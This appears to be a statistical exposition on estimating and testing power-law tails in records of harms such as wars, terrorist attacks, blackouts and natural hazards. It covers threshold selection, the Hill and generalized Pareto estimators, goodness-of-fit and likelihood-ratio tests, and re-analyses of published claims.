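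An analyst who uses the low threshold wrongly concludes, with apparent confidence, that the mean is infinite. The high threshold gives an interval that contains the true index but also a wide range of other values. The standard error doesn't reflect bias because it measures only random scatter, which is smallest at the low threshold, where the bias is largest.

Setting the threshold too low generally distorts the estimate more than setting it too high. Clauset and colleagues generated 5,000 artificial data sets with a known threshold and fitted each with a range of assumed ones. The average estimate moved away from the true value quickly as the assumed threshold fell below the true one, and slowly as it rose above it. A threshold that may be too high is therefore safer than one that may be too low, if the record is large enough to leave sufficient events for the fit.

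Some analysts choose the threshold by eye, at the point where the plotted data become straight. Others draw a Hill plot, which shows the estimate of α for every possible threshold, and look for a stretch where it is stable. Both methods are subjective, and in a small record the Hill plot jumps about so much that an analyst can find more than one stable stretch. Analysts in finance commonly keep a fixed fraction of the observations, such as the largest tenth, or a number set by a fixed function of the sample size, such as its square root. For the 317 events, these rules would keep about 32 and 18 events. They prevent the analyst from picking a convenient threshold, but the threshold they give does not depend on where the power law begins.

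Clauset and colleagues prefer a rule based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. For each candidate threshold, the analyst fits α with the Hill estimator and compares two curves, the recorded share of tail events above each severity and the share that the fitted power law predicts. The distance is the largest gap between the curves, and the analyst chooses the threshold that makes it smallest. The curves differ when the threshold is too low, because the tail then includes data that do not follow the power law, and when it is too high, because a small sample fluctuates.

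The rule worked well in simulations by Clauset and colleagues, but it needed about 1,000 tail events. They deliberately made the test hard by joining an exponential curve to the power law so smoothly that the slope did not change at the threshold. With a sharper break, the rule would presumably need fewer events. Real records can also be harder, because some distributions, like the one in the table above, have no exact threshold. For these, the rule still seems to lead to the right index as the record grows, though Clauset and colleagues have no proof that it always will.

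The bootstrap accounts for uncertainty about the threshold. The analyst draws events at random from the original record, with replacement, to make a new record of the same length, in which some events appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then chooses the threshold and estimates the index again from the new record, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the estimates gives the error in the index.

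For deaths in terrorist attacks, with 547 tail events and an index of 1.4, the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.06, whereas Clauset and colleagues report about 0.2. Their threshold is 12 plus or minus 4, and the number of tail events has an uncertainty of 1,663 because a small shift in the threshold adds or removes many attacks. About 37 per cent of the bootstrap's artificial records omit the largest observed event, and none contains a larger one. This limitation matters most for small records.

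### The generalized Pareto distribution

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations in a sample, offers another route. It models the excess over the threshold, w = x − u, with the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess ≥ w) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ is the scale parameter and ξ is the shape parameter. When ξ is positive, the tail approaches a power law with index α = 1/ξ, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. The mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. When ξ is zero, the excesses are exponentially distributed, and when ξ is negative, they have an upper limit. A pure power law is the special case σ = ξu.

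A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies this choice. For a large class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. An analyst can therefore fit the tail without modelling the smaller events or assuming in advance that the tail is fat. The theorem does not give a value for the threshold, so the analyst still has to trade bias against variance when choosing one.

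The extra parameter makes the estimate less certain. When both parameters are estimated by maximum likelihood, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. In the example with 20 events, an index of 1.2 corresponds to ξ = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.41. The 95 per cent interval for ξ runs from 0.03 to 1.64, so α could be anywhere from 0.61 to more than 30. At the upper end of this range for α, the tail is practically exponential. The Hill estimator has less than half this standard error for ξ because it assumes a pure power law from the threshold upwards.

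The flexibility helps when that assumption fails. Because the 317 events in the earlier table follow a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, as real data seldom do, an analyst could use all of them. The interval for α would then be about 0.97 to 1.58, narrower than the Hill estimator gives with 20 events and free of the bias it has with 138.

Cirillo and Taleb used this approach on 565 armed conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They chose a threshold of 25,000 deaths, partly from a plot of the average excess over each threshold. The average excess rises in a straight line under a power law and stays flat under an exponential distribution. From the 331 conflicts above their threshold, they estimated ξ at 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12, which makes the tail index 0.67. The plot is of doubtful use at such a low index, because the mean is infinite when the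 index is 1 or less. The true average excess is then infinite too, and the plotted values depend mostly on the few largest wars.

### Averages that are usually too low

When the tail index is near 1, reporting the average severity in the record is usually worse than reporting an estimated exponent. If the index α is 1.2, the true average severity of tail events is 6 times the threshold. Events more than 100 times the threshold account for 40 per cent of that average, but only about one tail event in 250 is that large. About 92 per cent of records with 20 tail events contain none of them, and the averages in those records have a mean of 3.6 times the threshold. In the other 8 per cent, the mean is about 35 times the threshold.

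The recorded mean is correct when averaged over all possible records, but in a typical record it is much too low. If no very large event has occurred yet, the true mean is therefore probably higher than the recorded one. Taleb makes this point when he writes that the observed mean does not estimate the true mean under fat tails, whereas the tail exponent is less noisy.

An analyst can instead calculate the mean from the estimated index. In the example with 20 events, the upper end of the interval for the index gives a mean of 2.4 times the threshold, while values below 1 give no finite mean. This method corrects, on average, for large events missing from the record, but it makes the uncertainty obvious.

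For wars, Cirillo and Taleb had an index below 1 and therefore needed an upper limit. They took the world population, H, and a lower limit, L, and transformed each severity y into

z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

The transformation hardly changes severities far below H but moves H to infinity. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the transformed values and converted the result back into a finite average, which they call the shadow mean. After scaling past wars up to the present world population, they estimated a shadow mean of 36.9 million deaths for conflicts that killed more than 145,000 people, compared with a recorded mean of 17.7 million. For other thresholds, the shadow mean was 1.85 to 2.88 times the recorded mean. Taleb later gave the ratio as at least three.

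The direction of this correction is convincing, but its size depends partly on the chosen limit, H. Raising H from 7.2 to 9 billion increased the shadow mean to 40.4 million, which Cirillo and Taleb regard as practically unchanged. By the same arithmetic, halving H would reduce the shadow mean by roughly a quarter. The calculation also assumes that the power law continues up to wars that kill much of humanity, but no war in the record has killed more than 19 per cent of the people alive at the time.

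### Different exponents for the same wars

More estimates of the tail index have been published for wars than for most other harms, and they differ. Newman analysed wars between 1816 and 1980, as did Clauset and colleagues. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) used a newer list of wars and a different measure of severity. The table shows these results alongside those of Cirillo and Taleb.

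| Source | Conflicts | Severity | Threshold | Tail events | Published figure | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman | 119 wars, 1816–1980 | battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries | 3 | about 80 (implied by the error) | density exponent 1.80 ± 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Clauset and colleagues | 115 wars, 1816–1980 | the same | 2.1 | 70 | density exponent 1.7 ± 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Clauset | 95 interstate wars, 1823–2003 | battle deaths | 7,061 | 51 | density exponent 1.53 ± 0.07 | 0.53 |
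| Cirillo and Taleb | 565 conflicts, AD 1–2015 | deaths of soldiers and civilians | 25,000 | 331 | shape parameter 1.50 ± 0.12 | 0.67 |

The similarity between the published figures of 1.53 and 1.50 is not evidence of agreement, because one is a density exponent and the other is a shape parameter. A heavier tail has a smaller density exponent but a larger shape parameter.

The estimates of 0.80 and 0.7 come from different thresholds, which Newman set by judgement and Clauset and colleagues set with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov rule. The two studies' lists of wars also seem to differ slightly. Newman's standard error implies at least 70 wars above a threshold of 3, but the other study has only 70 above the lower threshold of 2.1. Convention and the formula for the exponent don't explain the gap, because both studies report density exponents from maximum likelihood. A difference of 0.1 is small beside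 an error of 0.2. The quoted error of 0.09 makes the disagreement look more serious than it is because, as Newman points out, it leaves out uncertainty about the threshold.

The lower index of 0.53 is probably due more to how severity is measured. The Second World War caused 16.6 million battle deaths, over 2,000 times the threshold of 7,061. It caused 106 deaths per 10,000 people, about 35 times the threshold of 3. By that measure it ranks below the war of 1932–1935 between Paraguay and Bolivia, which caused 382 per 10,000. Dividing by population brings the largest wars closer to the rest, which tends to raise the index. Clauset prefers absolute numbers because dividing by population assumes that everyone contributes equally and independently to the violence, and he sees little evidence for that. An analyst interested in the risk to an average citizen might still want the relative measure.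 Clauset's list also differs in including only wars between states, so the measure may not explain the whole gap.

Later papers can make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. For example, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) also gives an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 above 7,061 deaths, but it repeats the earlier fit to the same 95 wars. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports a range in the literature that converts to a tail index of 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the dates and types of war included. It also finds higher exponents for single events within wars than for whole wars, and its simulations show that adding up events into wars can account for the difference. Studies of attacks and studies of wars can therefore find different indices without contradicting each other.

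All four estimates in the table lie below 1, but they differ in how strongly they exclude a finite mean. With an error of 0.2, the interval around 0.7 reaches 1.09. The interval around 0.80 ends at 0.98, and it stays below 1 only because it treats the threshold as certain. The other two intervals stay well below 1. Cirillo and Taleb also checked how much their result depended on particular wars. They drew 100,000 bootstrap samples with the threshold fixed, and fewer than 0.5 per cent gave an index of 1 or more. When they removed up to a tenth of the tail events at random, the index rose above 1 in less than 1 per cent of cases, mostly when the removed events included the largest, such as the two world wars.

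## Testing a power law against its rivals

The Hill estimator returns a tail index for any list of severities, even one drawn from a log-normal or exponential distribution, and its standard error does not show whether a power law is the wrong model. Clauset and colleagues therefore follow the fit with a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether the data lie further from the fitted power law than chance would explain, and a likelihood ratio test, which compares the power law with other distributions. Both tests need more large events than most records of harm contain.

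### The goodness-of-fit test

Even true power-law data never match the formula exactly, so the analyst uses simulated records to find out how large a mismatch to expect.

1. Fit the power law to the real record of n events. This gives a threshold u, an index α and k tail events. Note the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the recorded and the fitted curve.
2. Simulate a new record of n events. With probability k/n, draw an event from the fitted power law. Otherwise, pick one of the real events below the threshold at random.
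3. Fit the simulated record from scratch, with its own threshold and index, and measure its distance from its own best fit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of simulated records with a larger distance than the real one.

To know the p-value to within ε, the analyst needs at least 1/(4ε²) simulated records, or 2,500 for an accuracy of 0.01. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less.

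The refitting in step 3 is essential because fitting a curve brings it closer to the data. Standard tables for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance assume a distribution fixed in advance, so an analyst who relied on them would accept too many poor fits. With 100 tail events and a known threshold, a distance of 0.11 has a p-value of about 0.17 in those tables but about 0.05 after refitting.

The power law is the model under test, so a small p-value counts against it, and a large one means only that the data do not rule it out. In most research, by contrast, the researcher hopes to reject the model under test, so a small p-value supports the researcher's claim. When the claim is a power law, anything that weakens the test, such as a shorter record or a higher threshold, makes the claim more likely to pass. Clauset and colleagues therefore prefer a limit of 0.1 to the more common 0.05, which they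 think would let through distributions with only a very small chance of being power laws.

When the fitted model is correct, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Virkar and Clauset (2014) note in *Power-Law Distributions in Binned Empirical Data*. A p-value of 0.9 therefore does not mean that the power law is 90 per cent likely to be true, and a test that rejects when p is below 0.1 will reject about one true power law in ten.

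### Why samples of 100 nearly always pass

Clauset and colleagues tried the test on artificial samples from three distributions, all starting at a severity of 15: a power law with a tail index of 1.5, a log-normal with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, and an exponential in which events exceed that minimum by 8 on average. In samples of 100 or fewer, the average p-value was above 0.1 for all three. With larger samples, it fell towards zero for the log-normal and the exponential but stayed high for the power law.

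The exponential result is more surprising because an exponential tail is thin. The largest of 100 such events would typically be about 55, less than four times the lower limit. A steep power law approximates an exponential tolerably well over so short a range.

If the threshold is known, the test rejects the power law at the 0.1 level when the distance exceeds about 0.21 with 20 tail events, 0.10 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000. The best-fitting power law in this experiment differs from the log-normal by at most 0.04 and from the exponential by at most 0.07. Chance alone often produces larger gaps in a sample of 100, so most samples of that size will pass the test, though some will fail because random scatter adds to the gap.

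The distance is also insensitive to errors about the largest events, and collecting more data reduces this problem only slowly. Most tail events lie just above the threshold, so the distance mainly reflects the fit there. Suppose the fitted power law puts 1 per cent of tail events above some very large severity and the true share is 0.1 per cent. The fit then overstates the share of these events tenfold, but the gap between the curves at that severity is only 0.009, so the record can still pass the test comfortably.

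### The likelihood ratio test

A record that passes may still fit another distribution as well or better. Clauset and colleagues compare two candidates by fitting each by maximum likelihood and adding up the differences between their log densities:

R = Σ [ln f₁(x_i) − ln f₂(x_i)].

If f₁ is the power law, a positive R means that the recorded severities are more probable under the power law, and a negative R means that they are more probable under the rival. The sign alone is unreliable, since a few different events could reverse it. A method by the econometrician Quang Vuong estimates how much R would vary by chance. If s_d is the standard deviation of the k differences in the sum, then

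z = R / (s_d √k)

approximately follows a standard bell curve when neither model is really closer to the truth. The p-value is the chance of a z at least this far from zero in either direction. In this test a small p-value means that the sign of R can be trusted, whereas in the goodness-of-fit test it means that the power law fits badly.

In a sample of 100 events from the log-normal in the experiment above, the log-likelihood of each event is on average about 0.012 higher under the log-normal than under the best-fitting power law, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The expected R is therefore −1.2, which makes the data about 3.4 times as probable under the true model. But R varies by about 1.4 from sample to sample, so z is about −0.9 and p about 0.38, which is too weak to decide between the models. Since z grows with the square root of k, a typical sample would need roughly 350 tail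 events to reach p < 0.1.

Clauset and colleagues measured how often the test picks the wrong distribution. They drew 1,000 samples of each size from a power law and another 1,000 from a log-normal, estimated the threshold separately for each sample, and classified the samples. When they went by the sign of R alone, the error rates fell as samples grew but were still "uncomfortably large" at moderate sizes. When they counted only errors with a p-value below 0.05, the rate dropped to a few in a thousand, even for modest samples. It dropped because samples with an insignificant R no longer counted as errors. Those samples did not count as correct answers either, so the low error rate does not mean that the test usually identifies the right distribution.

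The comparison also somewhat favours the power law. Both models are judged on the events above a threshold, which is set where the data look most like a power law. If a log-normal described the whole record well, its fit to the smaller events would not count. Virkar and Clauset regard comparing models with different thresholds as an open problem.

An analyst can't test a power law against every possible rival. Clauset and colleagues point out that a family of curves with enough adjustable parameters will nearly always fit better than a power law, so the analyst has to decide beforehand which alternatives are reasonable.

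### Nested models and the cut-off

The power law with cut-off needs a different calculation because it contains the pure power law as a special case (λ = 0), which makes the two models nested. The model with the cut-off always fits at least as well, so the sign of R is known in advance.

Vuong's formula also fails here. If the pure power law is true, the fitted λ approaches zero as the record grows, and the two fitted densities become the same. The differences in the sum and their standard deviation both shrink to zero, which leaves z close to 0/0. The usual substitute relies on a standard result for nested models. If the smaller model is true, twice the size of R approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for the one added parameter. At the 0.1 level, the cut-off is worth including if R is below about −1.35, where the data are nearly four times as probable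 with the cut-off as under the pure power law.

A significant result rules out the pure power law in favour of one with a cut-off. An insignificant result means the record gives no reason to add a cut-off, but it does not show that there is none, since the cut-off may begin beyond the largest recorded event.

### Why the log-normal is so hard to exclude

The earlier formula for the log-normal's local slope follows from its density. Writing y for ln x and taking the logarithm of the density gives

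ln f = constant − y − (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The derivative with respect to y is −1 − (y − μ)/σ², so on a log-log plot the density falls with a local slope of

1 + (ln x − μ)/σ².

For a power law, the slope is α + 1 everywhere. For a log-normal, the slope steepens by 2.303/σ² with each tenfold increase in severity, because that increase adds ln 10, or 2.303, to ln x. The slope therefore steepens by 0.58 when σ = 2 and by 0.26 when σ = 3.

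Few events lie far enough into the tail to show the bend. Of 100 events above 15 from the log-normal with σ = 2, only about eight exceed 150. The Hill estimate would typically be 1.03 from all 100 events and 1.48 from the top eight, but the second estimate has a standard error of about 0.5, so the record is too small to establish that the index rises, even though it does.

More data help less when σ is larger. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 events from a log-normal with μ = 0 and σ = 3 and fits a power law to the largest 100, which typically run from about 1,000 to about 70,000. The Hill estimate would be close to 0.98 with a standard error of 0.10, which suggests an infinite or nearly infinite mean, although the true mean is about 90. The fitted power law differs from the true tail by at most 0.02 in cumulative probability. Chance gaps between a sample and the distribution it came from shrink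 to that size only with more than 2,000 tail events.

There is a deeper difficulty, because the log-normal can imitate any power law as closely as one likes. Set μ = −ασ². The local slope becomes

1 + α + (ln x)/σ²,

and as σ grows the last term vanishes, leaving the slope of a power law with index α. With α = 1.2 and σ = 10, the slope steepens by only 0.023 per tenfold increase in severity. Such a log-normal would be absurd as a description of a whole record, since the median event would have a severity of e^(−120), but the analyst fits it only above the threshold. The stretched exponential behaves in the same way as β approaches zero.

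If μ and σ can take any values, the best-fitting log-normal fits at least as well as the power law, to within an arbitrarily small margin. The power law can fit significantly better only if the analyst or the software limits those parameters. Such limits may be sensible, but they are an assumption about the whole distribution and should be reported. The two models are also nearly nested, which makes Vuong's p-value less dependable when the power law is true. A more direct test uses the coefficient of variation of the logarithms, and researchers have applied it to epidemics.

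In Virkar and Clauset's experiments with severities sorted into bins, the likelihood ratio test needed 200 observations or fewer to decide reliably against the power law when the data were log-normal. It needed about 20,000 to decide reliably in favour of the power law when the data came from one, and records of large harms are far shorter than that.

### Severities in bins and round numbers

Some records give only ranges, or bins, such as 10 to 99 deaths. Virkar and Clauset adapted every step of the procedure to such data. The fitted power law gives the probability of each bin, and the analyst chooses the α that makes the recorded counts most probable. The analyst then computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance by comparing the curves at the bin edges. The simulated data are grouped into the same bins as the real record.

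If each bin is c times as wide as the one before, their standard error, converted to the tail index, is

(c^(α/2) − c^(−α/2)) / (ln c · √k).

For very narrow bins, this reduces to the usual α/√k. An analyst needs more tail events with binned amounts than with exact amounts to get the same standard error, and the table shows the ratio.

| Each bin spans a factor of | Index 0.7 | Index 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
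| 2 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 15 |

Virkar and Clauset warn that bins in powers of ten can require nearly eight times as many events as bins in powers of two, but this figure applies to steep tails with an index above 2. For heavier tails, precision falls only modestly unless the bins are as wide as the hundredfold bands for financial loss described earlier.

Binning does more damage to the tests. In simulations, log-normal samples of up to about 300 observations passed as power laws, and coarser bins raised that number. For California earthquakes, the test rejected the power law on the exact measurements but not on the same data binned in powers of ten (p = 0.18). With only two bins above the threshold, some value of α matches the counts perfectly, so there is nothing left to test. With three bins, a log-normal, which has two parameters, can usually match them perfectly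 too. A five-grade scale of harm therefore provides little evidence about the shape of the tail, however many incidents it covers.

Rounding can cause the opposite error, making a record look further from a power law than it is, because death tolls often cluster at figures such as 1,000 or 5,000 while simulated severities do not. Belzile and Davison (2026) note in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that the standard tables for some common goodness-of-fit tests hold only for unrounded data. An analyst who simulates the comparison can round the simulated severities in the same way as the recorded tolls.

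### Criticism of the threshold rule

The goodness-of-fit test depends on the threshold, which Clauset and colleagues choose by minimising the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (Drees, Janßen and colleagues, 2018) examines this rule in the simplest case, where every observation follows the same power law and the best choice is to keep all the data. For large samples, the rule kept at least 90 per cent of the data in about three in five cases, but it discarded more than a quarter in about one in four cases and more than half in 8.4 per cent of cases.

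Discarding data makes the estimate less accurate. With 100 observations, the typical error of the index was 33 per cent larger than with all the data, and the gap approached 37 per cent as the sample grew. The errors also no longer follow a bell curve. Intervals from the simple formula should miss the true index 5 per cent of the time, but they missed it more than 8 per cent of the time.

Drees and colleagues obtained accurate intervals in this case by replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 2.74. Suppose the rule keeps all 100 observations and the estimate is 1.3. The simple interval, 1.05 to 1.55, excludes an infinite mean, but the corrected interval, 0.94 to 1.66, allows one. The correction applies only to data that follow a power law throughout, which real records seldom do. For other data, the bootstrap that Clauset and colleagues recommend is at least meant to account for the choice of threshold.

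A threshold that is too high also makes the goodness-of-fit test less likely to reject a power law, because fewer events remain to show a departure from it. For claims about harm, this matters more than the loss of accuracy, because the rule's usual error is to set the threshold too high, which makes the claim more likely to pass.

Researchers have proposed many other ways to choose the threshold. Belzile and Davison describe one that Murphy, Tawn and Varty published in 2025. For each candidate threshold, it fits a generalized Pareto distribution to many resampled versions of the data and compares the fitted quantiles with the observed ones. It then selects the threshold with the smallest average discrepancy. In Murphy, Tawn and Varty's simulations, this method estimated extreme quantiles more accurately than two earlier ones. Collings and colleagues modified it the same year to give more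 weight to the largest events, which leads to much higher thresholds. The two versions can therefore select very different thresholds for the same record, and the better choice depends on whether the analyst cares about the tail as a whole or its far end.

Some methods test the fit at one threshold after another and stop when the result is acceptable. Running many tests on overlapping data raises the chance of a false result. Belzile and Davison note that a popular correction for repeated testing is not strictly valid here, though its errors seem small in simulations. They also criticise a proposal to choose the threshold with the highest p-value, because that would amount to choosing at random if the data followed the model exactly.

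Large samples do not remove the problem either. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026) gives results for three kinds of simulated data with 10,000 and 100,000 observations. The typical error of the uncorrected Hill estimate ranged from 0.23 to 0.46. A proposed correction that uses only the observed data reduced the mean squared error by 11 per cent for one kind and made practically no difference for the other two. A likelihood formula for whole numbers cut the typical error to 0.02 for one kind but did worse than the uncorrected estimate for the other two.

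### When events are not independent

Both tests assume that events are independent, but wars spread to neighbouring countries and a successful attack can inspire imitators. A record of linked events contains less information than an independent sample of the same length, so it differs more from the true distribution. The simulated records are independent, so the real one looks like a bad fit by comparison, even if the power law is true.

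The standard test of a power law also assumes that the values are independent. A rejection can therefore mean that the power law is wrong, that the values are dependent, or both, and the test cannot show which. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) makes the same point. Gerlach and Altmann (2019) demonstrated the problem in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*. They constructed sequences of 100,000 values that follow a power law in the long run but in which each value depends on the one before, and the test rejected the power law almost every time.

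One remedy is to estimate how far apart two values must be before they are practically independent, shuffle the sequence, and keep only as many values as the original sequence had independent ones. In the example, the distance was 407 places, which left about 245 of 100,000 values. The test then rejected the true power law 5 per cent of the time, as it should at the significance level used. But this method discards so much data that a record of 200 linked events might shrink to a few dozen, and a sample that small would pass almost any test.

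The remedy is useful even if nobody knows how far the dependence extends. Gerlach and Altmann repeat the test with different numbers of values and report how weak the dependence would have to be for a rejection to stand. They expect dependence to make comparisons between models overconfident too, so a significant likelihood ratio from dependent events may also overstate the evidence for the favored model.

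*Non-parametric power-law surrogates* (Moore, Yan and Altmann, 2022) tests a power law without estimating its index, α. Under a power law for whole numbers, two lists of the same length are equally probable if their values have the same product, whatever the index. Two attacks with 12 and 35 deaths have a product of 420, so they are exactly as probable as two attacks with 20 and 21 deaths, or with 15 and 28. The method creates simulated records by redistributing the prime factors of the real values among the events, while keeping every event at or above the threshold. The test has the intended rate of false rejections at any sample size. Other versions also preserve part of the order of large and small events, which allows for some kinds of dependence. However, controlling the rate of false rejections does not make the test better at detecting a false power law in a short record.

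### Rejected, favoured or undecided

A power law is rejected if it fails the goodness-of-fit test or if a rival fits significantly better. The better model may be a log-normal with a very heavy tail, so rejection does not show that extreme events are unlikely, though people often take it that way. The tail may even be fat, since Virkar and Clauset's method can, as they acknowledge, reject a distribution whose power law begins beyond the recorded range. With 10,000 tail events, a gap of 0.01 between the data and the fitted power law is enough for rejection, and a departure that small may not matter for the purpose at hand.

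A power law is favoured over a rival if it passes the goodness-of-fit test and fits significantly better than the rival. Fitting better than an exponential shows that the tail is heavier than exponential, but a log-normal's tail is too, so this is not evidence for a power law in particular. A power law that fits better than its rival but fails the goodness-of-fit test is not favoured, because it may only be the better of two bad models. Clauset and colleagues found two data sets where a power law fit better than a rival but failed the test.

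The result is inconclusive if the power law passes but no likelihood ratio is significant. Authors often report this as "consistent with a power law", which is true but leaves out that the data are also consistent with the rivals. An inconclusive result does not mean that the models are equally likely or that the choice between them is unimportant. With 100 tail events from the log-normal with σ = 2, the result is usually inconclusive. Yet the best-fitting power law implies that one tail event in 1,200 is at least 1,000 times the threshold, compared with one in about 70,000 under the log-normal. Clauset and colleagues advise analysts in this position to look for evidence outside the record, such as a known mechanism that would produce one distribution rather than the other.

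## How published power-law claims have fared

Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that other researchers had suggested might follow power laws, including battle deaths and the words in *Moby Dick*. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test. The seven that failed were earthquakes, wildfires, personal wealth, the sizes of web requests, visits and links to web sites, and the metabolic network of a bacterium. The test wrongly rejects about one in ten true power laws, so chance would explain two or three failures, but six of the seven had p-values that round to 0.00.

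The comparison with the log-normal was much less conclusive. At a significance threshold of 0.1, the log-normal fitted better in five cases and the power law in one, the web requests. The other 18 were undecided, though the number of species per mammal genus was borderline. The web requests had already failed the goodness-of-fit test, so none of the 24 data sets both passed that test and significantly favoured the power law over the log-normal. Even word frequencies, the only case in which Clauset and colleagues found the power law truly convincing, had a p-value of 0.69 in this comparison.

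The log-normal had the higher likelihood in 21 of the 24 comparisons, but this is weak evidence for it because a log-normal can approximate any power law.

Clauset (2009), in *Power laws and all that jazz, redux*, rates the support for a power law as good for one data set, moderate for ten and absent for three. "Moderate" means that the power law passed the goodness-of-fit test but other distributions were also plausible, so these ten results are inconclusive. For the remaining ten data sets he lists a power law with a cut-off, though six of them had passed the test as pure power laws. A data set without support for a power law can still have a heavy tail. Wealth is one of the three without support, but Clauset describes it as highly skewed and heavy-tailed, with too much structure for a simple power law.

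People have also reported undecided results as failures. In their 2012 review, *Critical Truths About Power Laws*, Stumpf and Porter wrote that numerous reported power laws had been tested and that "the overwhelming majority of them failed". The Overcoming Bias blog post *Rah Power Laws* notes that only seven of 24 failed in the work they cite for this claim, by Clauset and colleagues. The claim would be close to the truth if "failed" meant that not every rival had been ruled out, but a power law may still be correct in that case.

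### Six records of hazards

Six of the 24 data sets concern harmful or potentially harmful events. The table gives the results with exponents converted to the tail index.

| Record | Severity | Tail events | Tail index | Goodness-of-fit p | Against log-normal | Support for power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars, 1816–1980 | battle deaths per 10,000 people | 70 | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 0.20 | undecided | moderate |
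| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 | deaths | 547 | 1.4 ± 0.2 | 0.68 | undecided | moderate |
| US blackouts, 1984–2002 | customers affected | 59 | 1.3 ± 0.3 | 0.62 | undecided | moderate |
| Solar flares, 1980–1989 | peak gamma-ray intensity | 1,711 | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 1.00 | undecided | with cut-off |
| US wildfires, 1986–1996 | acres burned | 521 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 0.05 | log-normal better | with cut-off |
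| California earthquakes, 1910–1992 | amplitude of motion | 11,697 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.00 | log-normal better | with cut-off |

The power-law claims for wars, terrorist attacks and blackouts are all undecided. Clauset and colleagues also consider the log-normal and the stretched exponential plausible for wars and attacks. The terrorism record has about eight times as many tail events as the war record, but still too few to tell the distributions apart.

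For blackouts, the likelihood ratio test could not exclude even an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail (p = 0.23), but this does not show that the exponential fits well. An exponential fitted to the tail would give a record of this length less than one chance in 700 of containing a blackout as large as the largest observed, which affected 7.5 million customers. This bound follows from the average over all 211 blackouts, which limits how large the average tail event can be. The test was probably inconclusive because much of the power law's advantage depended on a few events, which makes the comparison unreliable. A goodness-of-fit test of the exponential itself would be a useful addition.

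The solar-flare record passed the goodness-of-fit test easily, with a p-value of 1.00, yet adding a cut-off to the power law made the data about 90 times as probable. A record can pass the test despite such a departure because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is insensitive to the few largest flares, where the cut-off takes effect. Shalizi, who worked on the study with Clauset and Newman, discusses the implications on his blog, Three-Toed Sloth (2012). Disaster scenarios based on the distribution of solar flares depend on whether the tail is a pure power law. If the data support that form only weakly, he argues, the scenarios lack empirical evidence, and in some cases the existing evidence counts against them. His argument removes a reason to expect a giant flare but gives no reason to think one is impossible.

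### Natural hazards tested again

Corral and González (2018), in *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited*, applied a single procedure to 15 data sets on natural hazards. They tried 50 thresholds for each tenfold range of sizes and simulated 1,000 records for each goodness-of-fit test. They rejected any fit with a p-value below 0.20, a stricter limit than the usual 0.1. They also kept only thresholds above which a power law fit better than a log-normal in a likelihood ratio test. They then fitted log-normals separately and chose them over power laws where they covered a much wider range of sizes.

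| Record | Events | Events in power-law tail | Tail index | Tenfold ranges covered | Preferred description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes, southern California | 179,255 | 2,883 | 0.66 | 5.9 | power law |
| Earthquakes, worldwide | 48,636 | 97 | 1.09 | 2.1 | two power laws joined |
| Fireballs from asteroids and comets | 748 | 278 | 1.02 | 3.1 | power law |
| Wildfires, Angola | 17,643 | 1,294 | 0.82 | 3.6 | log-normal |
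| Wildfires, Canada | 408 | 13 | 1.28 | 0.7 | log-normal, or power law below 12,000 hectares |
| Sinkholes, Kentucky | 101,095 | 511 | 1.49 | 2.2 | log-normal |
| Tropical cyclones, two ocean basins | 1,065 | 56 | 2.58 | 0.6 | power law in the middle range only |
| Rain clusters, by area | 5,037,333 | 165 | 5.48 | 0.4 | none |

The preference for log-normals for fires and sinkholes applies to the record as a whole. In Kentucky, a power law fitted the 511 largest sinkholes better than a log-normal did, but the log-normal was preferred overall because it described 17,624 sinkholes. In Angola, the power law also fitted the largest fires acceptably, but the log-normal covered more than four times as many fires. Corral and González call these log-normals truncated, but in both places they are truncated only at the lower end, so they set no maximum size.

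The log-normal is therefore the better summary of all fires, but there is less reason to use it for the largest ones. The choice also affects estimates for fires larger than any recorded. Both curves for Angola put about 1,290 fires above 63 hectares. But for fires at least ten times as large as the largest recorded one, the expected number in a record of the same length is about 0.21 under the power law and about 0.045 under the log-normal.

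The two earthquake studies tested different things, so the later result does not necessarily contradict the earlier rejection. Corral and González used seismic moment, a physical measure of an earthquake's size, for the years 1981–2010. Their threshold, about magnitude 3.4, agrees with independent estimates of the size above which the region's instruments detect earthquakes reliably. The earlier study's threshold had an error about 100 times its value, so the fit may have included small earthquakes that the record covers poorly.

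The similar indices of 0.64 and 0.66 do not agree either, because a tail index depends on the scale used to measure severity. If one measure is proportional to another raised to the power c, its tail index is the other's divided by c. Each one-unit step in earthquake magnitude multiplies the amplitude by 10 and the seismic moment by about 32, or 10^1.5, so an index of 0.66 for moment corresponds to roughly 1 for amplitude. For the same reason, sinkholes have an index of 1.5 to 1.8 by area but 3.0 to 3.6 by diameter. The tail indices of different harms can be meaningfully compared only if their scales are comparable.

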